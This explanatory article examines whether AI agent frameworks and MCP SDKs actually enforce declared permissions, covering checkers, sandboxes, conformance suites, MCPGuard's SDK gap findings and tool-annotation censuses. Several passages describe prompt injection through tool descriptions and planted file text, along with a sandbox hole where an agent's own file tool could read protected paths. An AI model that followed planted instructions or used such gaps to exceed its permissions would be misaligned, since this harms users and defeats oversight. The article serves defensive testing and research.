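# Testing whether AI agent frameworks enforce the permissions they declare

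## What is a permission policy for an AI agent, and what does enforcing it mean?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading and editing files, running programs, querying a database or sending a message. A permission policy is a stated limit on those actions, such as a line in a settings file that forbids changes to a folder, a permission attached to an access token, or a label marking a tool as read-only. To enforce the policy, a program must intercept the model's requests before they take effect and block those the policy prohibits. Researchers and standards bodies have begun to test whether such programs do this by comparing the declared limits with what agents can do.

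The software around the model is called an agent framework, or harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and describe a safety and permissions component in each, which determines what can run, what needs approval first and what can never run. These components vary widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, caps cost and the number of steps, and leaves isolation to the container the user chooses. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines written rules, a second language model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files, programs and network a process can reach.

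Many of an agent's tools come from outside the framework, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now governs it. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, cite a survey of some 177,000 MCP tools. The share of tools that can change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, so a call that exceeds its permissions is now more likely to change something.

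### One tool call, from proposal to effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a club's meeting minutes. The minutes are in one folder, and the user has declared that the agent may read that folder and do nothing else. The agent reaches the files through an MCP server, a program that provides tools the agent can call.

Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three programs: a host, a client and a server. The host is the application the user works in, and it holds the conversation and coordinates the model. The client runs inside the host and handles the connection to one server, which runs either on the user's machine or on the network. The host is responsible for security policies and the user's consent, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. It can only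 state requirements for the people who build hosts and servers. In these, MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks one that an implementer may set aside for a good reason.

A request to read the March minutes passes through these stages:

1. **Listing.** The client asks the server which tools it has. Each entry carries a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for the arguments and perhaps some labels. A limit can already apply here. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server may list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. A host can also hide tools: Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes how a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's view.
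2. **Proposal.** The model produces the name of a tool and a set of arguments. This is only text, and no file has been touched. Any restraint at this stage comes from the model's training and instructions.
3. **The checker.** The part of the host that applies the rules compares the proposal with them and returns one of three verdicts: allow, ask or deny.
4. **Approval.** On "ask", the host shows the user the proposed call and waits for an answer.
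5. **The server.** The client sends the call on. The server MUST validate the inputs and apply access controls of its own. A remote server that uses access tokens also has to check the token that came with the request.
6. **The operating system.** A local server opens the file through the operating system, which applies the rights of the account the server runs under, and the limits of a sandbox if the server is in one. A remote server does its work on another machine, where the user's sandbox has no reach.
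7. **The result.** The file's contents travel back to the host, which SHOULD validate them before it passes them to the model. A limit at this stage can keep data from the model. It cannot undo a deletion.

Coding agents also have built-in tools that don't use MCP. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code can reach the same files through file tools, which run inside its own process, or through shell commands, which start separate processes. The sandbox restricts shell commands and anything they start. Permission rules apply to the file tools and also determine whether a shell command may start. But Anthropic documents that a rule against reading a file does not stop a script from opening that file directly; the user has to turn on the sandbox to prevent that. A user who blocks one path may therefore leave the other open, and testing one path doesn't show whether the other is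 blocked.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) compared a design that puts every permission check in one central program with one that splits the same checks between a gateway and the service behind it. Both designs blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. In this small test, where the checks ran mattered less than whether they used the right facts: who is calling, which resource the call would really touch, and whether anyone has granted that caller access to it.

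### Kinds of declared policy

The user's limit on the minutes folder could be written down in several places, not all of them equally binding. In a blog post on tool labels, the MCP maintainers distinguish between declarations that are hints and those that are contracts (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A hint informs someone's decision, while a contract is enforced by a program even if no one pays attention to it.

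| Declared policy | Who writes it | Who is meant to enforce it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scope | The service defines it; the user or an administrator grants it | The server that receives the token | Binding, if the server checks |
| Tool description | The tool's developer | Nobody | Hint to the model |
| Tool annotation | The tool's developer | Nobody directly; a host may act on it | Hint to the host |
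| Manifest | The developer of a tool or extension | The program that loads it | Binding only if the loader turns it into limits |
| Allow, ask and deny rules | The user, the project or the organisation | The host's checker | Binding on the calls they match |
| Approval setting | The user or the organisation | The host | Binding on when to ask, silent on the answer |
| Sandbox mode | The user or the organisation | The operating system | Binding on processes inside the sandbox |

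In OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, a scope is a named permission attached to an access token. One scope might allow reading files and another writing them. The host sends the token, but the server has to check it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this mechanism optional and applies it to servers reached over the web. Local servers take their credentials from the environment they start in, so a user who installs one may have no scopes to inspect.

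A tool description can look like a limit without enforcing one. "Reads files in the minutes folder" helps a model choose the right tool, but it does not prevent the tool from reading other folders. Liu requires that the surrounding system should still allow or refuse the same calls if someone rewrites the description and changes nothing else. Descriptions are also a security risk because a malicious developer can hide instructions in them, where the model reads them and the user usually does not. Acharya and Gupta list this among known attacks.

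Tool annotations are four yes-or-no labels that cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy data, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the wider world. If a developer omits a label, its default assumes the worst case. The labels are only hints. The Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it, and they recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee. However, a host can base a binding rule on a hint. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a call to a tool labeled destructive. If a destructive tool is falsely labeled as non-destructive, this rule doesn't apply to it, even when Codex works correctly.

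A manifest is a file in which a developer lists the permissions that a tool or extension needs. It limits the tool or extension only if the program that loads it enforces the list. Even then, the program relies on the list being trustworthy. Liu notes that the security claims for ChainCaps, a system that restricts how data may pass between tools, apply only to trustworthy manifests.

Allow, ask and deny rules come closest to what most people mean by a permission policy, and they also have the most authors. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design choices for agent frameworks, lists the person, the project, the organisation and other tools as sources of rules, and notes that teammates or whoever sent the project can write the project's rules. These sources can contradict one another, so a framework needs an order of precedence. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask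 rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. If an organisation denies every shell command, a project cannot use a narrower allow rule to permit one of them. Claude Code also applies a project's allow rules only after the user has marked the folder as trusted, but applies its deny and ask rules immediately because they only restrict.

OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for its sandbox mode, which determines what the agent is technically able to do, and its approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. If a user combines a read-only sandbox with a policy of never asking, Codex can read files but can't write to them, and it won't ask for permission to do so. According to OpenAI, the other sandbox modes let the agent edit within its workspace or give it full access.

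An approval setting requires the agent to ask before it acts, but it doesn't determine the answer. The person who answers may not be paying attention, and some requests may never reach a person, since Codex can send eligible ones to a reviewing model. In headless mode, an agent runs without a user present, so "ask" has to be handled another way. Claude Code has a mode that refuses these requests, while *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of eight coding agents, found some whose documented default is to permit them. For these reasons, Liu treats approval as a condition added to a grant, never as a substitute for one. A user who may only read a calendar should not be able to authorize sending its contents to a stranger by clicking "yes".

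Sandbox modes are the firmest limits in the table, but also the most often missing. In the July 2026 versions that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw had no sandbox, Pi left it to extensions, and Claude Code's was optional. In such agents, unless the user supplies a container or similar isolation, only the operating system's ordinary file permissions can block an action that the checker lets through.

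### Conformance and three questions that resemble it

Conformance means that the software enforces the policy as declared. A conformance test compares the declared policy with what the software does, and does not assess whether the policy is a good one.

Testing whether a policy is enforced requires an exact statement of it, and a settings file alone does not always supply one. By default, when Claude Code's sandbox is on, sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt even if the user has written a general rule to ask before every shell command. Anthropic documents this behaviour and explains that the sandbox boundary replaces the prompt. A tester who had read the settings file but not the manual would mistake this for a failure. Li writes one reference policy about effects, translates it into each product's rules as faithfully as their syntax allows, and reports documented permissive modes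 separately from rules that fail. Documented behaviour may still surprise users, who can fairly complain about the design or the documentation, but it does not show that a rule failed.

Adequacy is whether the policy itself is sensible. A perfectly enforced rule can still allow far too much. *Aletheia* (2026) tests one part of adequacy, whether a coding agent needs each permission requested in a project's instructions. The method runs the same task twice from the same starting files, once with every requested permission and once with one permission removed from the sandbox. The instructions stay the same because changing them would also change what the agent is trying to do. If the result of the restricted run still passes the project's tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task, even if the agent was refused along the way and found another route. The comparison only works if the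 sandbox actually withholds the permission, so this test relies on conformance and cannot establish it.

Rules about single calls also cannot prevent every harm, so a policy can be fully enforced and still be too weak for its purpose. In Liu's experiments, every rule held, but checks on each call could not stop the agent from sending sensitive text as an ordinary argument to a destination it was allowed to use.

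Obedience is whether the model stays within the limits on its own. An agent told to read only the minutes folder may comply nearly every time, but the instruction doesn't enforce that limit. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes instructions, which shape what the model tries to do, from permission rules, which Claude Code enforces whatever the model tries. A sound checker blocks forbidden requests even when the model disobeys. If the checker has a large gap, an obedient model can leave it unnoticed for months because it never makes the requests that would reveal it.

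*SaltBench* (2026), a protocol for measuring how working methods affect agents that write machine-checked software, had such a hole. Its sandbox denied reads of certain paths, but only for shell commands and the programs they started. The framework's own file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and no rule covered it, so the agent's own tools were not blocked from those paths in any scored run. A test with a planted marker file confirmed the gap. The agents' behavior in the scored runs could not settle whether the paths were protected, because agents may leave a gap unexploited. The fix added 132 tool rules alongside the 11 paths in the sandbox. With the new rules off, the marker appeared in the agent's final message. With them on, the agent reported that it could not read the file, and the marker appeared nowhere in the transcript.

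Injection resistance is a system's ability to withstand prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, an email, a file or a tool description so that the model will follow them as if they came from the user. If one set of minutes contained a sentence telling any AI reader to delete the folder, a resistant system would treat that sentence as part of the minutes, not as an instruction to follow. Current models cannot reliably tell planted instructions from the user's, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, and annotations do not help them do so.

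Enforcement matters most when the model fails to resist an attack. Anthropic recommends using permission rules and the sandbox together because the sandbox still holds after an injection has got past the model's judgement. But a failed attack is poor evidence of enforcement, because the model may have ignored the planted instructions. When Liu ran a DeepSeek model on 24 tasks with planted attacks and no execution controls, the model reached four of the attackers' goals, and the other attacks failed anyway. For the main comparison, Liu therefore replaced the model with a script that issued each forbidden request directly, so that the outcome depended only on the checks. This isolates conformance but doesn't estimate how often a real model would make such requests.

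### Two ways to be wrong

A checker can fail by permitting an action whose effect the policy prohibits (an over-allow), or by stopping an action the policy permits or sending it to the user for approval (an over-block). For example, the earlier agent, which may only read the minutes folder, might make ten requests.

| Request | Under the policy | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read the March minutes | Permitted | Allow |
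| Read the April minutes | Permitted | Allow |
| List the files in the folder | Permitted | Allow |
| Search the folder for a name | Permitted | Deny (over-block) |
| Read a letter in another folder | Prohibited | Deny |
| List the files in another folder | Prohibited | Allow (over-allow) |
| Save a summary in the minutes folder | Prohibited | Allow (over-allow) |
| Rename the April minutes | Prohibited | Deny |
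| Delete the March minutes | Prohibited | Deny |
| Send the minutes to a website | Prohibited | Deny |

Six requests would have a prohibited effect and the checker permitted two of them, so the over-allow rate is 2/6, or 33%. Four requests were legitimate and the checker stopped one, so the over-block rate is 1/4, or 25%.

A checker can easily get a perfect score on either rate alone. One that refuses everything has an over-allow rate of 0/6, which looks flawless on a security test, but its over-block rate is 4/4, so the agent cannot read any of the minutes. A checker that asks the user about everything gets the same two rates. A checker that allows everything has an over-block rate of 0/4 and an over-allow rate of 6/6. Combining the two kinds of error into one score does not help much either. The checker in the example is right seven times out of ten and the one that refuses everything is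 right six times out of ten, even though only the first is of any use.

The choice of denominator matters too. Adding ninety harmless requests to the test would lower the over-allow rate from 2/10 (20%) to 2/100 (2%) without any change to the checker. To prevent this, Li includes in the security rate only inputs that produce a prohibited effect when run, and measures the handling of harmless commands separately. Liu's 18 violations and 25 legitimate workflows serve the same purpose on a smaller scale.

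Strict checking can stop agents from finishing harmless tasks. ShellPlan, Li's proposed replacement for existing checkers, let through none of 4,174 attack cases, but agents using it finished 74 of 100 harmless tasks, compared with 93 of 100 with no checker.

Both rates count every error equally, although listing the files in another folder and saving an unwanted file may matter very differently to the files' owner. They also measure the checker's decisions, not the final outcome. If the agent in the example ran inside a read-only sandbox that covered the tool it was using, the operating system would refuse to save the summary even though the checker had allowed it. The agent would still get the list of files in the other folder, unless the sandbox also restricted reading.

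## What does the official MCP conformance suite check, and what does it leave out?

The MCP project publishes a conformance suite, a set of automated tests that check whether software follows the protocol's specification. The suite mainly serves the ten official SDKs (software development kits), libraries that handle MCP messages so that developers of hosts and servers don't have to write that code. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of gaps in these libraries, cites more than 97 million downloads a month for the Python and TypeScript SDKs. If an SDK doesn't enforce one of the protocol's rules, programs that use it won't either unless their developers add their own check.

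In this suite, conformance means following the protocol, not enforcing a user's permission policy. The two overlap only where the protocol has its own access rules, such as those for access tokens.

### Scenarios and checks

The suite runs scenarios, which are scripted exchanges between a client and a server. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, it tests a client by starting a server made for the scenario, running the client against it and recording the messages. To test a server, it connects as a client, sends requests and records the responses. It then runs checks on the recording, each covering a particular requirement. The scenario for opening a connection, for example, checks the protocol version and the client's stated name and version number.

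An SDK is a library and can't run by itself, so its maintainers write an example program for the suite to test. In *SDKs Tiering System*, Harper and Weinberger (2025) proposed a server with simple tools that return a greeting, an image or a series of log messages. They started with servers because most developers who use the SDKs build servers. A pass shows that the SDK behaves correctly in a program written for the test. The SDK's score does not cover the tools, settings and access rules that a company adds when it builds its own server on the SDK.

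The contributor rules in the Model Context Protocol's *AGENTS.md* favour a few scenarios with many checks, partly to save resources, since every SDK runs the suite whenever its code changes, and partly so that maintainers can measure progress as, say, seven checks out of ten. A check reports a failure if an SDK breaks a MUST and a warning if it ignores a SHOULD. The automated runs treat warnings as failures, so an SDK in the top tier has to satisfy both.

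Anyone who adds a scenario must also supply a deliberately faulty program and show that the new check catches the fault. A run against a correct program shows only that the check raises no false alarm.

Maintainers whose SDK doesn't yet pass every scenario can list the ones they expect to fail. The automated run then reports an error only if an unlisted scenario fails or a listed one passes. The second check keeps the list up to date. A successful run may therefore mean only that nothing has changed, and a reader needs the SDK's score to learn how much of the suite it passes.

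### From test results to tiers

The scores help place each SDK in one of three tiers. Harper and Weinberger proposed the tiers in October 2025 in SEP-1730, a Specification Enhancement Proposal, which is the type of document the project uses to change the protocol or its own procedures. They wanted developers to know which features each SDK supported and how quickly its maintainers would fix bugs. The table combines the current requirements in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* with the July 2026 assignments in Model Context Protocol's *SDKs*.

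| Tier | Pass rate | New protocol features | Critical bugs fixed | SDKs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Before the new specification's release | Within 7 days | TypeScript, Python, C#, Go |
| 2 | 80% | Within 6 months | Within 2 weeks | Java, Rust |
| 3 | No minimum | No commitment | No requirement | Swift, Ruby, PHP, Kotlin |

Tiers 1 and 2 also require documentation, stable releases and published plans, so an SDK can pass every test and still be in Tier 3.

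The pass rate covers only the required tests for the version of the specification that the SDK targets. It leaves out tests that the suite marks as pending or skipped, tests of experimental features and optional protocol extensions, and tests of compatibility with older versions unless the SDK claims to support them. A score of 100% therefore means that the SDK passed every test in this selected set, which may cover much less than the full specification.

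An implementer who believes that a test contradicts the specification can open an issue citing the relevant text. Once one of the suite's maintainers applies the "disputed" label, the test doesn't affect any SDK's tier until the maintainers resolve the dispute. Under SEP-2484, which set out this procedure, the specification is authoritative, so a test that contradicts it is a bug. Either side can take a fundamental disagreement to the project's core maintainers. Suspending disputed tests protects an SDK from losing its tier to a faulty test, but a Tier 1 SDK may be breaking a rule whose meaning is still under discussion.

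An SDK can also lose its tier. A Tier 1 SDK may drop to Tier 2 if even one test on its latest stable release fails continuously for four weeks, and a Tier 2 SDK may drop to Tier 3 if more than 20% of the tests fail for that long. Either may also be demoted if issues go unaddressed for two months. The SDK Working Group decides each case and records its reasons. Under the group's charter, the maintainers of every official SDK are members by default, so the people who grade the SDKs are largely those who write them. A separate conformance project writes the tests.

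### The PHP SDK in August 2026

A single conformance score can hide where an SDK fails. In an audit on 19 August 2026, the PHP SDK scored 67 out of 67 on the server side but 10 out of 50 on the client side, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. Nearly all of the client's failures were in authorization, where it failed 38 of the 39 scored scenarios. It passed nine of the other eleven, and the two failures concerned reconnecting after an interrupted stream and handling default values when a server asks the user a question.

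The specification sets out how a client should obtain and use access tokens, and the PHP client did not yet do most of this. The missing parts included registering with an authorization server, requesting the right scopes and verifying which authorization server had issued a response. Some of these gaps would only prevent a client from signing in. Failing to verify the issuer is more serious because it leaves the client without a safeguard, but the score counts both kinds of failure equally.

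The maintainers had already declared each of these failures in the SDK's lists of expected failures. As a result of the audit, the SDK stayed in Tier 3. To move up, it needed 80% on the client side and its first stable release.

The August audit appears to be the latest with a published breakdown. In November 2026, Model Context Protocol's *mcp / sdk* still described the PHP SDK as experimental until its first major release. The SDK's maintainers measure conformance weekly and warn that scores for the newest version of the specification change whenever the suite gains scenarios. A later percentage is therefore directly comparable with August's only if it comes from the same release of the suite. Official tier assessments use a fixed release, so a new check can't lower an SDK's tier until an assessment adopts a later release.

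The PHP SDK's perfect server score also calls for some caution. In June 2026, two months before the audit, the suite did not yet test whether an SDK's server demands and checks access tokens. Unless someone added such tests over the summer, the score does not cover authorization, which the SDK handled badly where the suite did test it.

### Mapping each requirement to a check

SDK maintainers have to turn a long specification, written in English, into code. Until 2026, the project had no rule to keep the conformance tests up to date with the specification, so an SDK could reach 100% while lacking major new features that nobody had written tests for. SEP-2484, which Model Context Protocol lists as a final proposal from March 2026, is meant to fix this.

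Under SEP-2484, a proposal that changes the protocol's observable behaviour cannot become final until someone has written a scenario for it. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* set three conditions:

- The suite contains a scenario labelled with the proposal's number.
- A traceability file lists every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal's specification section, and gives for each one either the check that tests it or the reason for leaving it out.
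- The proposal's reference implementation, a working example of the new feature, passes the scenario.

A reference implementation shows that the feature can be built, but it is only one reading of the specification. A test defines what every implementation must do. If two SDKs behave differently and both maintainers believe they are right, the test either resolves the disagreement or reveals that the specification is ambiguous.

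The rule applies only to observable behaviour, meaning anything the program at the other end of the connection could detect. This includes messages, HTTP status codes and headers, redirects during sign-in, and the output and exit code of a local server. The rule is limited in this way because the suite tests SDKs in ten languages by exchanging messages with them, so it has no access to what a program stores, logs or shows on a screen.

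An author can exclude a requirement if the behaviour is observable but the suite can't test it yet, or if the behaviour isn't visible in the exchange. In the first case, the author should link to an issue that tracks the missing feature. In the second, a stated reason is enough. The proposal's sponsor, who guides it through review, decides what counts as a requirement and verifies that the file is complete. The suite's maintainers, not the sponsor, review the test code.

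The resulting files make it possible to count what the suite leaves out. mcpkit, an MCP library outside the official set, publishes a summary of them. In June 2026, mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage* listed twelve proposals, and adding up its rows gives 79 requirements with a check, 78 with an exclusion and two with neither. Eighteen of the exclusions are harmless, because a later proposal had made the requirement unnecessary or moved it to an optional extension. Most of the others concern behaviour that leaves no trace in messages. These examples from the summary show where the line falls:

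| Requirement | Treatment | Reason for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A client must not use one authorization server's credentials with another | Check | |
| A client must keep separate records for each authorization server | Exclusion | Internal storage |
| A server must reject state that someone has altered in transit | Check | |
| A server must protect that state's integrity, for example with a cryptographic code | Exclusion | Internal choice of method |
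| A client should show a meaningful error when registration fails | Exclusion | User interface |
| A server must apply suitable access controls to each tool, resource and prompt | Exclusion | Not testable through protocol messages |

Several of these exclusions matter little because a related check covers the consequence. For example, if a server rejects altered state, how it detects the alteration matters less. The summary lists no such check for the exclusion in the last row.

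SEP-2484 suggests looking for weak coverage by comparing a proposal's exclusions with its requirements. If a proposal has ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, it may be hard to test, or its author may have stopped early. By this standard, the proposal on caching lists of tools deserves a closer look, since 13 of its 20 requirements have exclusions. Most of those 13 concern how a client manages its own cache, which is hard to observe from outside. But mcpkit's summary gives this proposal the status "pass", as it does for any proposal whose non-excluded requirements all have checks. This status means only that the checks exist, whether or not any SDK passes them.

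Older parts of the protocol may have no traceability file, because SEP-2484 does not apply to proposals that were final before it took effect. The files list only requirements in the text of a proposal, so a limit that appears only in the specification's machine-readable schema, which defines the fields of every message, would not need a row.

### MCPGuard and the gaps behind a perfect score

Sun and colleagues looked for exactly such missing limits. Their program, MCPGuard, compares the specification with an SDK's code instead of exchanging messages with a finished server. They define a conformance gap as a constraint that the specification declares and the SDK does not enforce. If S is the set of structural constraints in the schema, B the set of behavioral constraints in the text, and V the set of constraints that the SDK enforces, then:

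Gap = (S ∪ B) \ V

The gap is everything in the specification's two sets that the SDK does not enforce. A structural constraint applies to a single message, for example by requiring a field to be present, to hold one of certain values or to stay within a range. A behavioral constraint applies to a sequence of messages. For example, a server must not send the user to a web page for an answer if the client has declared that it supports only forms. Such a request can be well formed and still break the rule because of what the client declared earlier.

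MCPGuard's structural track reads each constraint from the schema and looks for the matching rule in the SDK's own definition of the message. For example, when a server asks the host's model to generate text, the request can include a field called costPriority, which expresses how much cost should matter in the choice of model. The schema limits this field to numbers from 0 to 1. The Python SDK accepts only numbers in it but sets no minimum or maximum. MCPGuard flags the difference, then confirms it by passing the value 1001.0 to the SDK's real code, which accepts it. A program that uses the SDK could therefore receive this value and would have to reject it itself.

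The comparison uses no language model, but it can still raise false alarms because an SDK may enforce a rule in a different place or form. Of 44 structural candidates in the two SDKs, 27 remained after the test with real code.

MCPGuard's behavioral track covers rules written in prose, which can't be checked by simple comparison. It extracts the rules by searching for words such as MUST, selects SDK functions that mention the same terms, and asks GPT-5.5 three times whether the code omits the required check. If most answers are yes, MCPGuard treats the rule as a candidate violation. It then examines the surrounding code and, where it can, runs the forbidden sequence against the SDK in isolation.

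Only 5 of 39 behavioral candidates survived this stage. In one rejected case, the model reported a violation because the selected function didn't check that the connection had been set up, but an outer layer of the SDK refused the request. The low survival rate is a good reason to run the code before accepting a language model's reading of it as a finding.

The confirmed findings cover version 1.26.0 of the Python SDK and version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript SDK:

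| Constraint that the SDK does not fully enforce | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| A required field must be present | 1 | 2 |
| A number must be within its range | 3 | 0 |
| An address, or a template for one, must have a valid form | 5 | 14 |
| Binary data must have a valid encoding | 2 | 0 |
| A check must take place before a certain action | 1 | 1 |
| The other side's stated capabilities limit what a program may send | 1 | 1 |
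| A mandatory authorization rule applies | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **19** |

Seven of the gaps occur in both SDKs, so the 32 findings concern 25 different constraints. Sun and colleagues reported the findings privately to the developers, who reproduced and confirmed them. The researchers are withholding identifying details until the developers fix the gaps, and they do not report that any fix has been released.

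Both SDKs belong to Tier 1. Sun and colleagues ran 30 applicable scenarios with 42 checks from the official suite against each SDK's example server, and neither SDK failed a check. Neither failed any required check in a second suite, from the company Yaw Labs, and neither suite revealed any of the 32 gaps.

This is largely because both suites mostly send valid messages, which test whether the SDK accepts what it should. To find a missing limit, a test has to send something the SDK should refuse. Even then, a test client that uses the same SDK may refuse to send the invalid message. In permission-checker terms, the official checks gave little information about over-allows.

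The official suite is still useful because it tests whether connections open, whether errors have the right form and whether the different parts work together over a network. Comparing definitions can't show any of this. Sun and colleagues recommend using both methods.

### Do the gaps reach real servers?

A missing check in an SDK matters less if the developers who use it add their own. To test whether developers do this, Sun and colleagues sent malformed values to 32 public MCP servers from providers including Adobe, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft. They wrote the messages without an SDK so that nothing on their own side would block them.

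Two of the values were malformed addresses in the information a client gives about itself when it connects. All 32 servers accepted both. The third was a malformed identifier in a request to read a resource. Of the 21 servers that could process such requests, 15 rejected it, five looked for the resource and reported that they couldn't find it, and one accepted it.

Most servers refused a bad value when it mattered for their work, either through their own code or through some other layer, but none refused one that was only descriptive. A malformed address in a client's description may well do no harm, and the study does not show that it led to any. It could become a problem if a program later displays or opens the address.

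The probe is also weaker evidence about the SDK than the laboratory findings are. Sun and colleagues point out that an outside test of a server can't tell whether a fault lies in the SDK or in the server's own code. They selected servers written in TypeScript, but that doesn't show which version of the official SDK each server used, or whether it used the official SDK at all. The 32 results are consistent with the finding that the TypeScript SDK lacks these two checks, but they don't prove that the missing checks caused them.

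MCPGuard's coverage is also incomplete. It matched about nine in ten of the schema's constraints to code in the Python SDK and slightly more in the TypeScript SDK. Of 485 behavioral rules, it found relevant code for 349 in Python and 339 in TypeScript, or roughly 70%. The study also doesn't measure how many real violations the language model missed in that code, so the five behavioral findings are a minimum.

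The study also covers only one version of the specification, from November 2025, and two SDK versions from the first half of 2026. The protocol has since changed substantially, and the Model Context Protocol project has announced a second major version of both SDKs. The results show that dozens of gaps existed despite a perfect official score in mid-2026, but not how many remain.

### What a pass says about permissions

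A high score is useful to a developer choosing an SDK because it means that programs built with the SDK can probably connect to others, agree on a protocol version, list and call tools, and return results in the right form. The client tests also check some protections, such as not sending one authorization server's credentials to another.

The conformance suite provides much less evidence about whether a server limits what its callers can do. Harper and Weinberger wrote that the conformance tests would include security validation, but SEP-2484 requires security tests only where they follow from a proposal's own requirements. The MCPGuard study adds little evidence on this question, since only one of its 32 findings concerns an authorization rule.

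In January, pcarleton (2026) proposed thirteen checks for servers that require access tokens. They would test whether a server refuses a request without a token, tells the client where to get one, and accepts a request with a valid one. None would test a token that lacks the scope for a particular tool. The proposal had not been merged at that time, and in June mcpkit's summary still listed the lack of server-side authorization tests as a reason for excluding requirements.

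The stated reason for excluding access controls, that they are "not testable via protocol messages", is questionable, because a server's refusal of a caller appears in a message. The suite lacks an oracle, a reference for which caller should have access to which tool. The summary gives nearly the same explanation for excluding the rule that servers should name all the scopes an operation requires. Only the server declares its requirements, so a test would examine the example program's settings more than the SDK. That is a fair reason to leave access controls out of a test of SDKs, but it also means that people who deploy a server can't rely on the SDK's score to know whether their own access rules work.

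The PHP SDK's documentation describes a component that checks scopes for each method and tool, but Model Context Protocol notes that the server performs no scope checks unless the developer configures a policy. Without one, a caller with any valid token can use every tool, including any that delete files, unless the tool's own code blocks the call. The SDK would still be working as documented, and its conformance score would not change.

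The suite is even less able to observe permission rules in the host. Suppose, in the minutes folder example, that the host's checker wrongly allows a deletion. The client sends a well-formed request to delete the file, and the server deletes it and returns a well-formed result. Both programs have followed the protocol, and a recording of their messages would contain no error because the messages never included the user's rule.

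## Do the tools on MCP servers do only what they declare?

A server can fully follow the protocol even if its tools do more than they declare. Checking for this requires a declaration to compare with each tool's behaviour, and many servers declare very little about their tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, started 195 servers drawn at random from the official MCP registry, a public catalogue, and requested their tool lists. Of the 2,766 tools listed, 58.8% had no safety annotations.

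Of the servers with tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Afsar estimates that servers that annotate only some of their tools make up at most about 1.5% of the population, although an earlier run found four. A user therefore can't assume that a developer who left harmless tools unannotated still annotated the dangerous ones.

A missing label defaults to the worst case, so omitting one is not a false declaration. A host that followed this default would also prompt users about many harmless tools, but Yao, Yang and colleagues found in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) that most hosts ignore the destructive label.

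### How the choice of servers changes the figure

Afsar's figure applies to a narrow group of servers. Afsar sampled 400 of the 7,258 active servers that run on the user's machine and come from npm, a public store of JavaScript packages, and tried to start each one once, without supplying credentials or making repairs. Of the 400, 150 failed to complete the opening exchange, 53 needed credentials and two packages were unavailable.

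The same test gave better results on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers. Two thirds of them started, and 41.5% of their tools had no annotations. Reference servers usually have annotations, so a sample with many of them makes the registry look better than it is.

Other samples give very different results. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, requested the tool list from every reachable remote server in the registry. One publisher supplied 45% of these tools and set all four labels on every one, so excluding that publisher nearly doubles the share of tools without labels. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, selected 100 servers by ranking GitHub projects by stars, a rough measure of popularity, and screening them by hand.

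| Sample | Tools | Without annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of local npm servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Hand-picked reference and popular servers | About 200 | 41.5% |
| Reachable remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| Reachable remote servers, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| 100 servers with many GitHub stars | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The star-ranked servers had the fewest annotations, so popularity alone doesn't explain why Afsar's hand-picked servers did well. The samples also come from different months of 2026. None of these figures gives the rate for all MCP servers. By August, half of the registry's servers were available only over the network, and the share of local npm servers, which Afsar could test, had fallen to 31%.

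A tool may also have labels without anyone having considered whether they fit, as the largest publisher appears to fill in the same labels from a template. In the full census, only 3.1% of tools were labelled destructive. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so their census measures what servers declare and not whether it is true. Some labels appear to be false. Yao and colleagues examined pairings of a destructive tool with a host, and in 5.4% of them the server had labelled the tool as safe and did not ask for confirmation itself.

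All but seven of the 2,766 tools in the random draw had a description, but most descriptions are too short to say what limits the tool has. In the star-ranked sample, 65% of descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, 28% added conditions for using it, and 7% mentioned a security restriction or a boundary on access. A tester who compares descriptions with code is therefore mostly checking the code against a phrase such as "convert a webpage to Markdown", which gives the tool's purpose but not its limits.

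### Comparing descriptions with code

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large comparison of MCP servers' code with their documentation. Its program, MCPDiff, uses a language model to summarise what a server's code does and what its README and manifest files describe, then calculates what share of the code's features appear in those files. In 1,393 of 10,240 servers, or about 14%, the share was below 80%.

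Servers with at least 1,000 stars had a larger share of such mismatches than those with fewer than ten, although the more popular group had only 105 servers. But the worst mismatches, with under 40% of features documented, were rare among popular servers, and none of the 19 most popular had one.

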